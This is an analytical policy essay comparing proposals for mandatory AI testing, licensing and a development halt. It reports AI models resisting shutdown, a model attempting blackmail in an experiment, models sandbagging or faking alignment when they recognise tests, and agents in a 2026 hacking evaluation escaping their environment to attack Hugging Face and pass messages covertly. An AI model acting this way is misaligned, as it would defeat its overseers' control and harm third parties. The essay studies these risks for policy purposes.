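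An agent that ignores a stop command keeps running whether it is trying to finish its work or to survive, but the motive affects the remedy. Clearer instructions and better training might fix a confused model, while a model that valued its own survival could get harder to stop as it became more capable. The experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

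Palisade showed its preference for striking cases over estimates of frequency most clearly in 2025, when it offered a bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine.

Briefings for lawmakers also leave out details. *AI Safety Briefing*, a document for congressional offices, includes the shutdown result and stresses that the model resisted despite the instruction, but does not mention that instructions reduce the behaviour. A legislator who later learned of the omission might trust the next warning less.

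Demonstrations do reach Congress, however. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post in Zvi's newsletter, covers a House hearing where the Republican Neal Dunn asked about an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

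### Measuring a dangerous ability

Mandatory testing makes the public safer only if testers can measure the dangerous property, the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and someone with authority acts on a bad result.

Hacking is among the easier abilities to measure, because the model either gets into the system or fails, but tests often underestimate how well models can do it. A low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Earlier research had suggested that language models were weak hackers without a lot of engineering, but in January 2025 Palisade reported that an agent with a simple prompting strategy solved 95 per cent of the problems in a standard hacking test. In November 2025 it reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93 per cent of the human entrants.

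A test result can also become obsolete after a model is released. Palisade needed one minute and a single chip to remove the safety training from the smaller version of Llama 3, whose weights Meta had published, and 30 minutes for the larger one. Testers would therefore learn little about what a criminal could do with such a model by checking whether it refuses dangerous requests. Mandatory tests of open models would have to include copies that the testers had deliberately retrained for harm.

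Rare behaviour is harder to rule out, even when the tests are realistic. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the clean results leave plausible:

highest plausible *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Even if the model passes 1,000 tests, it might still misbehave 0.3 per cent of the time, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million daily uses. A company could accept that many rude answers, but not that many attempts to escape.

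### Models that recognise tests

The formula assumes that the model can't tell a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls behaviour that undermines human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or pretend to share its developers' goals. A Palisade researcher, a ControlAI staff member and Hendrycks contributed to the agenda as individuals.

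If the model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the remainder are informative:

informative tests = *n* × (1 − *r*)

If *r*, the share of tests a model recognises as tests, is 99 per cent, 1,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as ten tests the model didn't recognise. Ten clean results are compatible with a model that misbehaves about a quarter of the time. Nobody can measure *r* reliably, because a model that hides its behaviour could also hide that it has noticed the test.

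A mandate might make this worse. Christiano argued in his lectures that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. A company legally required to pass a test has a strong incentive to train its model until it passes. The secret inspections in ControlAI's British bill would help, but companies could still train against similar tests of their own.

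Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. Casper and Mindermann warn that people may then struggle to understand and check the oversight itself. A government that accepted a developer's test report would rely partly on a second model's evaluation of the first, and both models might have the same faults.

### Tests that cause incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a safety test. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a test called ExploitGym. Like many testers, it had made the models less likely to refuse, because a refusal gives no measure of a model's ability. The models found a previously unknown flaw in network software, gained control of a machine with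 internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test.

The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that the agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups had found at least ten other undisclosed sites where the agents passed messages. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describe a similar Anthropic incident in which AI manipulated people. They cite an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute on agents' unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

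The attack is more persuasive evidence than Palisade's demonstrations because nobody set it up to make a point. Senator Maria Cantwell cited it at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing to argue for strong federal testing. But it is also a reason for caution about her proposal, because a mandate would increase the number of dangerous models run with some of their safeguards switched off, and a government laboratory with poor security could have the same accident. The law would need to set standards for the test environment as well as for the model.

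Mandatory testing would also have to apply early. METR has argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. In the case of OpenAI's unreleased model, a check at release would have come after the attack.

### Proving safety before running a model

ControlAI's demand that a model stay off until its developer has made its case does not fully avoid this problem, because testing a model means running it. The law would have to let developers run models inside a sealed facility, or accept other evidence, such as results from smaller models and records showing that the training data contained nothing about hacking. The British bill relies instead on its compulsory precautions, which an inspector can check without predicting how the model will behave.

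ControlAI asks for proof that a model "will not use" forbidden capabilities, rather than proof that it lacks them. A developer might argue that its model can hack but that a secure enclosure would prevent it from doing so. After July 2026, a regulator would have good reason to doubt this argument. Proof that the model lacks the ability would be safer, but harder to produce for a general-purpose model that writes software.

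Either kind of proof would be easy for a program that reads X-rays, but probably no developer could provide it today for the most capable models. The rule would in effect ban those models until the science of testing improved. No number of tests can prove that a behaviour will never happen, so regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If they allowed three failures in a million uses, testing alone would require about a million tests without a failure, none of which the model had recognised as a test.

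### Acting on a bad result

Companies are the first to see most test results. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), published by ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. Days earlier, the company had said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level on its own scale, in one of its models. The report does not show that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result, but outsiders would have more trouble finding out if it had.

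There are good reasons not to leave the decision to the developer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and by November OpenAI had what Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators". The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who would select them. An evaluator the company chooses and can dismiss is in a weak position to report bad news.

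The American government has shown that it will intervene without a settled standard. Zvi's *AI #176 Part 2*, from July, discusses an interview in which a departing White House adviser said that President Trump would never create a formal licensing system, even as officials were using emergency powers to delay the most advanced models. Developers of those models can't know in advance which test results would delay a release.

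The AI Kill Switch Act would provide a clearer rule. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, it would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model took a risky action its developer had not intended. A bad test result alone might not be enough, because the model must already have acted.

### Testing as a first step

Testing has wider support than any ban, and governments can begin with existing methods. Casper and Mindermann write that these methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Mandatory testing would catch some careless releases even if it missed a model deliberately hiding its abilities. It would also give governments trained staff and secure laboratories, which they would need for a licensing system or the technical body in the halt MIRI proposes. In August 2026 the Institute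 for Progress (IFP) proposed a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body.

Some advocates of a halt reply that testing legitimizes the development it is supposed to restrain. A company can present a passed test as proof of safety, even though the testers have only failed to find a danger. Clark's answer to Dunn shows how easily this happens, since Clark offered testing as reassurance about behaviour that a test had just revealed. Legislators may also feel that they have dealt with the problem once they pass a testing law.

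ControlAI's *For Strategic Partners* calls its list of policies "incremental steps", so the group does not object to gradual measures as such. The objection is strongest against a law that requires only reports, because a company could disclose an alarming result and carry on. It is much weaker against a law that automatically stops a model after a bad result and requires more testing before release after an unclear one. The FRONTIER Act falls between the two, because its emergency orders could stop a model after a very bad result but not after an unclear one.

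## Beliefs about alignment difficulty and whether the demands follow from them

Many people who distrust safety tests also expect alignment to be extremely hard. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. Dan Hendrycks also fears a loss of control, but he thinks developers can control today's systems reasonably well.

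"Alignment is hard" can mean several things. In *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares define the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without causing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks this will be very difficult may believe any of the following:

- Current methods will fail on AI that is smarter than people.
- A single failure would be fatal, so nobody could learn from it.
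- A solution needs decades of research.
- Tests will not give a warning in time.
- Weaker AI cannot do the research for us.

Someone can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Early aircraft often crashed because their designers' methods were poor, but other designers survived to improve those methods. If AI is like that, a worldwide halt would be excessive even if current methods failed badly.

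| Belief | MIRI | ControlAI | Conjecture | CAIS (Hendrycks) | Palisade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods will fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if AI takes over AI research | Sees no guarantee that they will work |
| One failure is fatal | Yes | Yes | Warned of extinction | Possibly, if AI takes over AI research | Possibly, once AI can plan far ahead |
| A solution needs decades | Probably | Planned for at least 20 years | Unclear | No, control is a continuing task | Unclear |
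| Tests will not warn in time | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Weaker AI cannot do the research | Yes | Unclear | Hoped that limited, human-like AI would be safe and useful | No, it will have to help | Unclear |

"Unclear" marks a gap in the evidence, not disagreement. The CAIS column relies on *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks signed as an individual.

### Why current methods might fail

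MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal to train an AI for, from inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to have that goal. It thinks inner alignment is the more basic difficulty, because developers can reward behaviour but cannot directly write a goal into the network.

MIRI's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but humans ended up wanting sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI similar stand-ins for its developers' goals, which will stop matching those goals once a smarter system has more options. The analogy has limits, since developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training examples, look inside the network and start again. MIRI accepts that machine learning is much less random than evolution,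 but argues that both find simple solutions first and build on them.

A more direct argument concerns how companies train models to behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rate highly. This already encourages flattery, and it breaks down when people can no longer judge the answers, for example if an AI designs a drug that no chemist understands. OpenAI said in July 2023 that its techniques would not scale to superintelligence for this reason, and set up a team to find better ones. It disbanded the team ten months later. OpenAI's statement is good evidence because it went against the company's interest, though it described the methods of 2023.

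Hendrycks and colleagues agree that rewarding good behaviour might be superficial, and compare it to teaching a psychopath to lie better to a parole board. But they think developers can also change a model's internal activity directly, and that the two techniques together give "reasonable though imperfect controls over current AI systems". They worry far more about a recursion, in which AI does AI research without people. They consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts one at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards.

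Miotti wrote in June 2026 that there was "no technical solution in sight", because AI is growing more capable much faster than researchers are learning to understand it. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models. The estimate shows how far research has to go, but not that it will fail.

Conjecture's founders originally responded to the same worry with an engineering proposal. In February 2023 Leahy and Alfour proposed "cognitive emulation", building AI that reasons in human-like steps and has known limits, so that people can predict what it will do. They considered it inherently dangerous to train the most general and powerful network possible, which was the usual approach. The rule against "unbounded" AI in *A Narrow Path* follows the same idea. In 2024 they joined Miotti and two others in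 publishing *The Compendium*, which warned that the race to build AGI would end in extinction and that safety research was not on course to prevent it. The five came from Conjecture and ControlAI, so *The Compendium* is evidence of a shared outlook, but it is not an official position of either organization.

### Whether people could learn from a failure

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". To explain why, MIRI uses Stockfish, a chess program that adjusts its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but never stops trying to win. An AI that pursued a goal in the real world with the same persistence would treat attempts to switch it off as obstacles. It would also resist changes to its goal, because a new goal would get in the way of the old one. Developers could therefore correct a weak AI with the wrong goal, but a sufficiently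 strong one would stop them.

MIRI expects such a contest to be very one-sided. As a minimum, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would still take time, but it expects fast thinkers to find ways to need fewer of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that there may be only one chance to control a recursion, since nobody could return to a safer version afterwards. They also describe a slower route to losing control, in which companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, people lose the skills to take those decisions back, and switching the systems off becomes too disruptive. No single failure is fatal, and at each stage people could still change course with some disruption. A halt on training would not fully prevent this, because MIRI's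 agreement lets people keep using existing models.

When Palisade published its shutdown results in July 2025, it wrote that current models posed little threat to human control because they were poor at long-term planning. It expected that agents able to carry out long plans against opposition would quickly escape human control.

### Warnings, time and help from AI

The table's last three beliefs determine how long a restriction would have to last and what could end it.

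MIRI doubts that behavioural tests can show whether an AI is trustworthy. Giving someone power in a board game while he knows you are watching does not tell you how he would use real power. Early warnings can also mislead, because the first models that try to deceive their testers do it badly, which makes the behaviour look harmless. If developers then reject every model whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with one whose dangerous reasoning they cannot see.

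Other organizations rely more on tests, but not completely. ControlAI's British draft also requires precautions regardless of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues support government tests of safeguards against misuse, but they say nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion on a large scale without risking disaster. Palisade's whole programme depends on the assumption that officials can learn something about future models from demonstrations on today's.

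MIRI thinks the work could easily take "multiple generations of researchers". It does not think a well-funded crash programme would help, because few people can recognize a good solution and many have an incentive to exaggerate their own. Scher and colleagues say, more cautiously, that alignment is probably difficult but nobody knows how difficult, so governments should be ready to wait for decades. Miotti and colleagues likewise chose the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* as a planning target.

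Hendrycks and his co-authors think it is a mistake to wait for a solution to alignment. They compare controlling a recursion to running a large institution, which can drift from its mission, so people would have to keep adapting their methods. If they are right, "alignment is solved" can never be an exit condition, and governments would have to decide how much risk to accept.

AI might shorten the wait by helping to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would be too smart and dangerous to trust. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more optimistic. Its author thinks it's unclear how hard it will be to make AI follow instructions reliably, and an AI that did so could help its developers correct its remaining faults.

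Some researchers hope to get useful work even from an AI they do not trust, by watching it closely and limiting what it can do. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would succeed, and doubt even more that anyone could be confident it had. MIRI's worry about recognizing good solutions matters here. An untrusted AI could still be very useful if experts can check a proposed solution more easily than they can invent one, but otherwise it could persuade them to accept a bad one. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers have little choice but to use AI for this work, because safeguards would need to improve as quickly as the AI, and only AI could work that fast.

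### The case for trial and error

The best argument against MIRI is that alignment has improved through the ordinary process of building models, seeing how they fail and fixing them. Each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so people can check it with the help of older models they understand better, and most of its faults appear while they are still easy to correct. The improved model then helps to check its successor, so nobody needs a complete theory in advance if every step is small enough.

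The philosopher William MacAskill criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book partly along these lines. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the two continued the argument in the comments. MacAskill puts the risk from AI at about 1 to 10 per cent, which he considers serious. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one year, which would leave some time to test and correct each new generation. He gives a much larger jump a 10 to 20 per cent chance. He asks how anyone can be confident that alignment work, including work done with the help of AI close to human level, will make no meaningful difference. Another reader asked in reply how anyone could be confident that it would be enough.

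MIRI's supporters answer that small steps do not remove the danger, because at some point AI still becomes able to defeat humanity. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* wrote that before this point "you can observe your failures and learn from them", while after it "failure kills the observer". On this view, everything researchers learn beforehand comes from systems that had no real chance of defeating humanity.

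Paul Christiano has objected that this argument conflates two claims, that people must get alignment right at the critical moment and that they can learn nothing useful before it. He is right that only the first follows. Bensinger accepts the distinction and says that present work is relevant but insufficient. They still disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over, and no experiment on those systems can fully settle that. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

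The events of 2026 support both sides to some extent. According to Miotti, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its hacking ability, so a developer recognized a danger before the public had access. In Palisade's robot trials, clear instructions made models resist shutdown less often. Casper and Mindermann concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests carelessness by companies rather than a failure of the methods.

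But Anthropic could measure Mythos's hacking ability, whereas MIRI worries about intentions that a model hides. Better instructions also did not eliminate shutdown resistance. The attack on Hugging Face in July is more worrying because nobody had told the models to do it, although OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for the test. It still matters that the attack alarmed Christiano, who had long defended learning from experiments.

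The record is strong evidence against trial and error as companies now practise it, and weaker evidence against doing it carefully. Trial and error requires that people survive failures and can study them, and both were true here. But none of the models involved could have taken over the world, so the incidents did not test the step MIRI fears, which is the move to models that could.

### The argument from a 10 per cent risk

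Scher and colleagues try to avoid this dispute by arguing that a halt would be justified even if the risk were much lower than MIRI thinks. Many experts, they say, put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is

0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths

without counting future generations. They point out that governments already impose strict rules, for example on nuclear power, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

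The 10 per cent figure is a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI could outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent covers any catastrophe on the scale of human civilization, not only extinction. The argument can still hold with a lower number. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly as many as in the Second World War.

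A more serious problem is that the size of a risk does not determine the remedy. Governments license and inspect nuclear reactors, and most have not banned them, so the nuclear comparison supports strict licensing at least as well as a halt. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, so a regulator would have no standard to apply. That may be true, but relying on it reopens the dispute that the 10 per cent figure was meant to avoid.

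MacAskill made a similar objection. He thinks a risk between 1 and 40 per cent calls for "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many less burdensome measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He said he knew nobody who both put the risk at 10 per cent and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it.

A halt might also fail. If *q* is the chance that it lasts until AI is safe to build, *a* the remaining risk if it lasts, and *b* the risk if it collapses, then

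risk with a halt = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

A collapse might leave the world worse off than before, because governments could resume the race in secret and in a hurry. The figures below are invented to show how much depends on the starting point.

| | Risk with no new policy | Risk with cheaper measures | Risk if a halt lasts | Risk if a halt collapses | Chance of lasting needed to beat cheaper measures |
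|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate estimate | 10% | 6% | 1% | 15% | 64% |
| MIRI's estimate | 90% | 85% | 1% | 95% | 11% |

Someone who shares MIRI's estimate should try a halt even if it will probably collapse, but someone whose estimate is 10 per cent needs to be fairly confident that a halt will last before trying one, unless less drastic measures would achieve almost nothing.

Waiting could also lose lives. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent half of those deaths, a delay would lose 30 million lives a year, and after about 27 years the total would match the expected loss of 800 million. Halving the world's deaths is a generous assumption, and MIRI's agreement would allow the use of existing AI and the development of specialized medical systems. The case for waiting is also much stronger if we count the generations who would never be born after an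 extinction. But the possible deaths from delay are a reason to prefer a pause of a few years to one of several decades, and Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially.

Bensinger argues that a good outcome from a race to superintelligence depends on several things going right at once, and that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent sure of all of them. The same reasoning applies to the pessimists. If the five beliefs about alignment were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. They are not independent, since unreliable tests also make it harder to check an AI's research, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, someone could find each of MIRI's claims likely without sharing its near-certainty.

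Bensinger told Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, that MIRI cared much more about support for slowing down, monitoring compute and involving governments than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or far higher. Shlegeris replied that the book had emphasized the stronger claim, which he and MacAskill thought it had failed to justify. Both points are reasonable. A risk of 20 per cent is enough to justify preparing for a halt, but committing the world to one for decades requires a stronger case.

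### Similar beliefs and different demands

MIRI and ControlAI have very similar views on alignment. "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us," Miotti and colleagues wrote in 2024, and MIRI would agree. But MIRI wants to stop general AI from advancing, while ControlAI would ban one class of system and leave other AI development legal.

Much of the difference depends on whether officials can recognize danger as it approaches. MIRI's drafters doubt that they can, so they set a low cap. ControlAI's draft relies on identifying particular skills, such as independent hacking, in time to act. Its restrictions could take effect too late if prediction is as poor as MIRI believes, but if prediction is better, MIRI's cap would stop a lot of harmless work.

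ControlAI's leaders do not seem much more confident in prediction than MIRI, and Miotti proposed a compute cap in 2023, so they probably chose a narrower law for political as well as technical reasons. A ban on superintelligence is easier to defend to a minister who wants AI for hospitals and the army.

Hendrycks is close to MIRI on what would happen in a recursion, where AI research is handed over to AI, yet he wants AI development to continue under deterrence. These positions are consistent because he thinks the gravest danger comes from a recursion, and he and his co-authors call attempting one "currently ill-advised". MIRI expects disaster from superintelligence whoever does the research, so in its view preventing a recursion would not be enough.

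Hendrycks's beliefs fit less well with his proposed safety standard. He wants the risk of disaster to stay near three in a million, but he relies on threats of sabotage that might only delay a determined rival for some years. If losing control of an intelligence recursion is the default, deterrence would have to work almost every time to meet that standard. He defends the strategy mainly on political grounds, as the best that rival governments will accept.

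By contrast, people with very different beliefs can support chip tracking. MIRI needs it to verify a halt. Miotti wants it so that countries can check that nobody is building a superintelligence, while Hendrycks wants it mainly to keep powerful AI from terrorists. The CAIS Action Fund also wants it to keep chips from China, which makes most sense if China could control the AI it ran on them.

Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can also support chip tracking. In its research agenda, MIRI argued to readers who doubted its warnings about alignment that an "off switch" for AI would still help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. MacAskill, who is far more optimistic than MIRI, denied that he opposed government monitoring of compute. An organization's support for chip tracking is therefore almost no evidence of what it believes about alignment.

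The shared demand would require governments to track different things depending on its purpose. A licence and a location check are enough to catch a chip smuggler, but to verify a halt, inspectors must also know what each chip is computing.

### The other premises

In its research agenda, MIRI rates four possible futures on four kinds of risk. In a US National Project, the American government races to control AI worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with little government intervention, roughly as they do now. Threat of Sabotage resembles MAIM. "Bad lock-in" is the risk that a harmful outcome, such as a dictatorship, becomes permanent.

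| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Leaving out the column on loss of control doesn't change the result, because the halt does at least as well as every alternative on each of the other risks. So by MIRI's own ratings, the case for a halt doesn't depend entirely on alignment being hard. But MIRI appears to have rated a halt that works. It lists "difficult to implement" as a disadvantage but doesn't raise the risk of war to account for the possibility that members would have to bomb a secret data centre.

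So the ratings depend on trust in verification. Miotti thinks inspectors could monitor a ban now but might not be able to in a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a moratorium in 2025 partly because it lacked verification, yet they expected spies to discover a rival's recursion in time to sabotage it. Both judgements can be right, because a state might learn enough to attack one project and still be unable to confirm that its rival is keeping to a moratorium. Someone who thinks neither inspectors nor spies would find a hidden project has little reason to support either a ban or a strategy that relies on sabotage, however hard alignment may be.

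The danger from rivals depends partly on how hard alignment is. MIRI says that when anyone builds a smarter-than-human AI, "the ASI has you", so it makes no difference whether the builder is a democracy or a dictatorship. If that is true, winning the race is worthless, and the United States gives up little by stopping alongside China. The more likely a government thinks it is that AI can be controlled, the more reason it has to fear a rival building it first. Hendrycks and his co-authors take both possibilities seriously, which explains why they want to restrain rivals and also compete with them.

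Some supporters of slower, controlled AI development think a superintelligence under Chinese control would be much worse than one under a democracy. They may therefore reject an agreement that gives China a veto, even if they accept almost everything MIRI says about the technical problem.

All sides worry about concentration of power. MacAskill fears that the wrong response to AI could centralize development enough to make it easier for a small group to seize power. Scher and colleagues think the present race is more likely to do this, and that a halt would leave time to build better institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues put "Pause AI" in a column of high-control policies, next to nationalizing AI companies, and recommend the middle column throughout. That middle column includes the threat of sabotage, and being in the middle does not by itself make it the safest option.

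Their views on what is politically possible also affect what they ask for. MIRI's drafters added a staged route to their agreement because governments were not ready for a halt. Miotti, who also sees little interest in Washington, has pointed to unusual allies such as Susan Rice, a Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, who both called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada also warned of the danger and called for binding limits, up to a ban. He compared the task to nuclear nonproliferation, which many people had also thought hopeless.

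An organization that believes only a halt can work also has to decide whether to say so. MacAskill worries that people who hear that message will give up, because they think a ban lasting decades will never happen. He described talking to someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that foolish and was annoyed to hear it. MacAskill suspected that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely responsible. This is one anecdote, and the book may well have persuaded other people to care about the problem for the first time. But if such reactions are common, a public campaign for a halt could lose the movement some of the money and support that smaller measures need.

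## Where the demands conflict

The organizations also disagree about what a company should be allowed to do now. Suppose an American company plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about seven and a half times the estimated training compute of GPT-5. The run would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed. The company has published a safety plan. The new model can't be tested before it exists, but the company's previous model and small trial versions of the new one have passed all their safety tests.

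### One training run under each demand

The run is legal today. California's SB 53 only requires the company to follow its own plan and report serious incidents. President Trump set up a federal process in June for sharing new models with the government before release, but it is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov.

| Demand | Is the run lawful? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement (2025) | No | The run is 500 times the cap; exceptions are for purposes such as medicine or safety testing |
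| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Not during the pause; perhaps afterwards | The company has federal authorization, and the model shows none of six forbidden traits |
| ControlAI's licences (2025) | Only with a licence | A regulator accepts the company's plan for managing the risks |
| ControlAI's ban, as drafted for Britain (2026) | Yes | The company takes the compulsory precautions, does not set out to improve skills such as hacking, and has a person approve each stage of any AI research the model does |
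| SB 1047, which the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored (2024) | Yes | The company can shut the model down and protects it from theft; it may not release the model at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Yes | The company registers and follows its safety framework; outsiders assess it if it is large enough |
| Palisade's reporting rules (2024) | Yes | The company reports its test results, and officials can interview its staff |
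| The Action Fund's chip controls | Yes | The chips are where their owner says they are |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) | No court decides | Rival states do not see the run as a bid for dominance |
| Voluntary pacing (2026) | Yes | The company decides how fast to go |

Conjecture is missing because the 2023 pause letter was Leahy's personal commitment, not company policy. ControlAI appears twice because it has never withdrawn its licensing proposal. According to Miotti, ControlAI's draft US bill would let AI development for defence and competitiveness continue, so the run would presumably be legal under that bill too.

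The Senate is also considering a testing bill, S. 2938, which would cover the run. According to the bill tracker CongressDocket, the bill applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lists "scheming behavior" as a reportable incident.

The company's plan and tests would matter in only some of these cases. They would be its main defence in court under SB 1047 and most of its application for a licence under ControlAI's proposal. They would not affect whether MIRI's cap or the Sanders–Casar pause applied, because both depend on the size of the run. If the company cut the run to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what GPT-4 took, it would avoid the licence, the pause and the FRONTIER Act, but the run would still be nine times MIRI's cap.

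### If the company goes ahead anyway

A company that defied the Sanders–Casar bill would face American prosecutors. Under MIRI's agreement, the American government would have to stop the training run, and if it refused, other members could eventually use force. Hendrycks and his co-authors also consider using force against a dangerous project, but under very different rules.

MIRI's agreement would normally require sanctions and diplomacy before any attack, and a public announcement of the attack. The size of the training run would be enough to put the company in breach.

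Under MAIM, a rival state decides for itself whether to act and can begin in secret. It would care less about the size of a training run than about whether humans or AI agents were doing the research. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP designed by human engineers might provoke only spying. A run a tenth that size might provoke sabotage if thousands of AI agents had designed it and were already planning the next one.

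A company could read MIRI's rules and know that it was breaking them, while under MAIM it would have to guess what Beijing thought. Public rules also have a drawback, because a government that announces an attack on an American data centre in advance gives the United States time to defend it and would find it humiliating to back down.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and in the House the next day.

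| Part | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|
| Restriction | No superintelligence and no system with a precursor trait; for now, no training, modification or fine-tuning of advanced AI |
| Trigger | Performance above human level or the power to disempower humanity; one of six traits; for the pause, 10²⁵ operations |
| Place | The United States, which would also have to seek agreements abroad |
| Enforcer | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
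| Exit condition | For the pause, a staffed department with safety rules; for the bans, none |

The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The 23 September press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The first version would have permanently banned what many people call AGI. Under the second, once the pause ended, a company could build a system that only matched human performance, provided it had none of the forbidden traits.

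The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard, and the new department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy those they had not yet released. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a chatbot that had started helping hackers, unless the bill has an exception for repairs.

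The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This condition does not depend on whether anyone has learned to align AI, and few government departments ever have every post filled. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened two months later, but it took over 22 existing agencies, whereas an AI department would have to recruit scarce experts in competition with the companies it regulated. The Senate would also have to confirm a secretary, so a President who disliked the pause could prolong it by not nominating one.

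The delay matters because the pause would bind only American companies. MIRI's drafters estimate that a Chinese competitor would catch up about six months after the United States stopped alone. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that people in the technology industry and elsewhere had raised this objection with Casar, who answered that no other industry sets its own limits based on its tolerance for risk. His answer is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it does not address competition from China.

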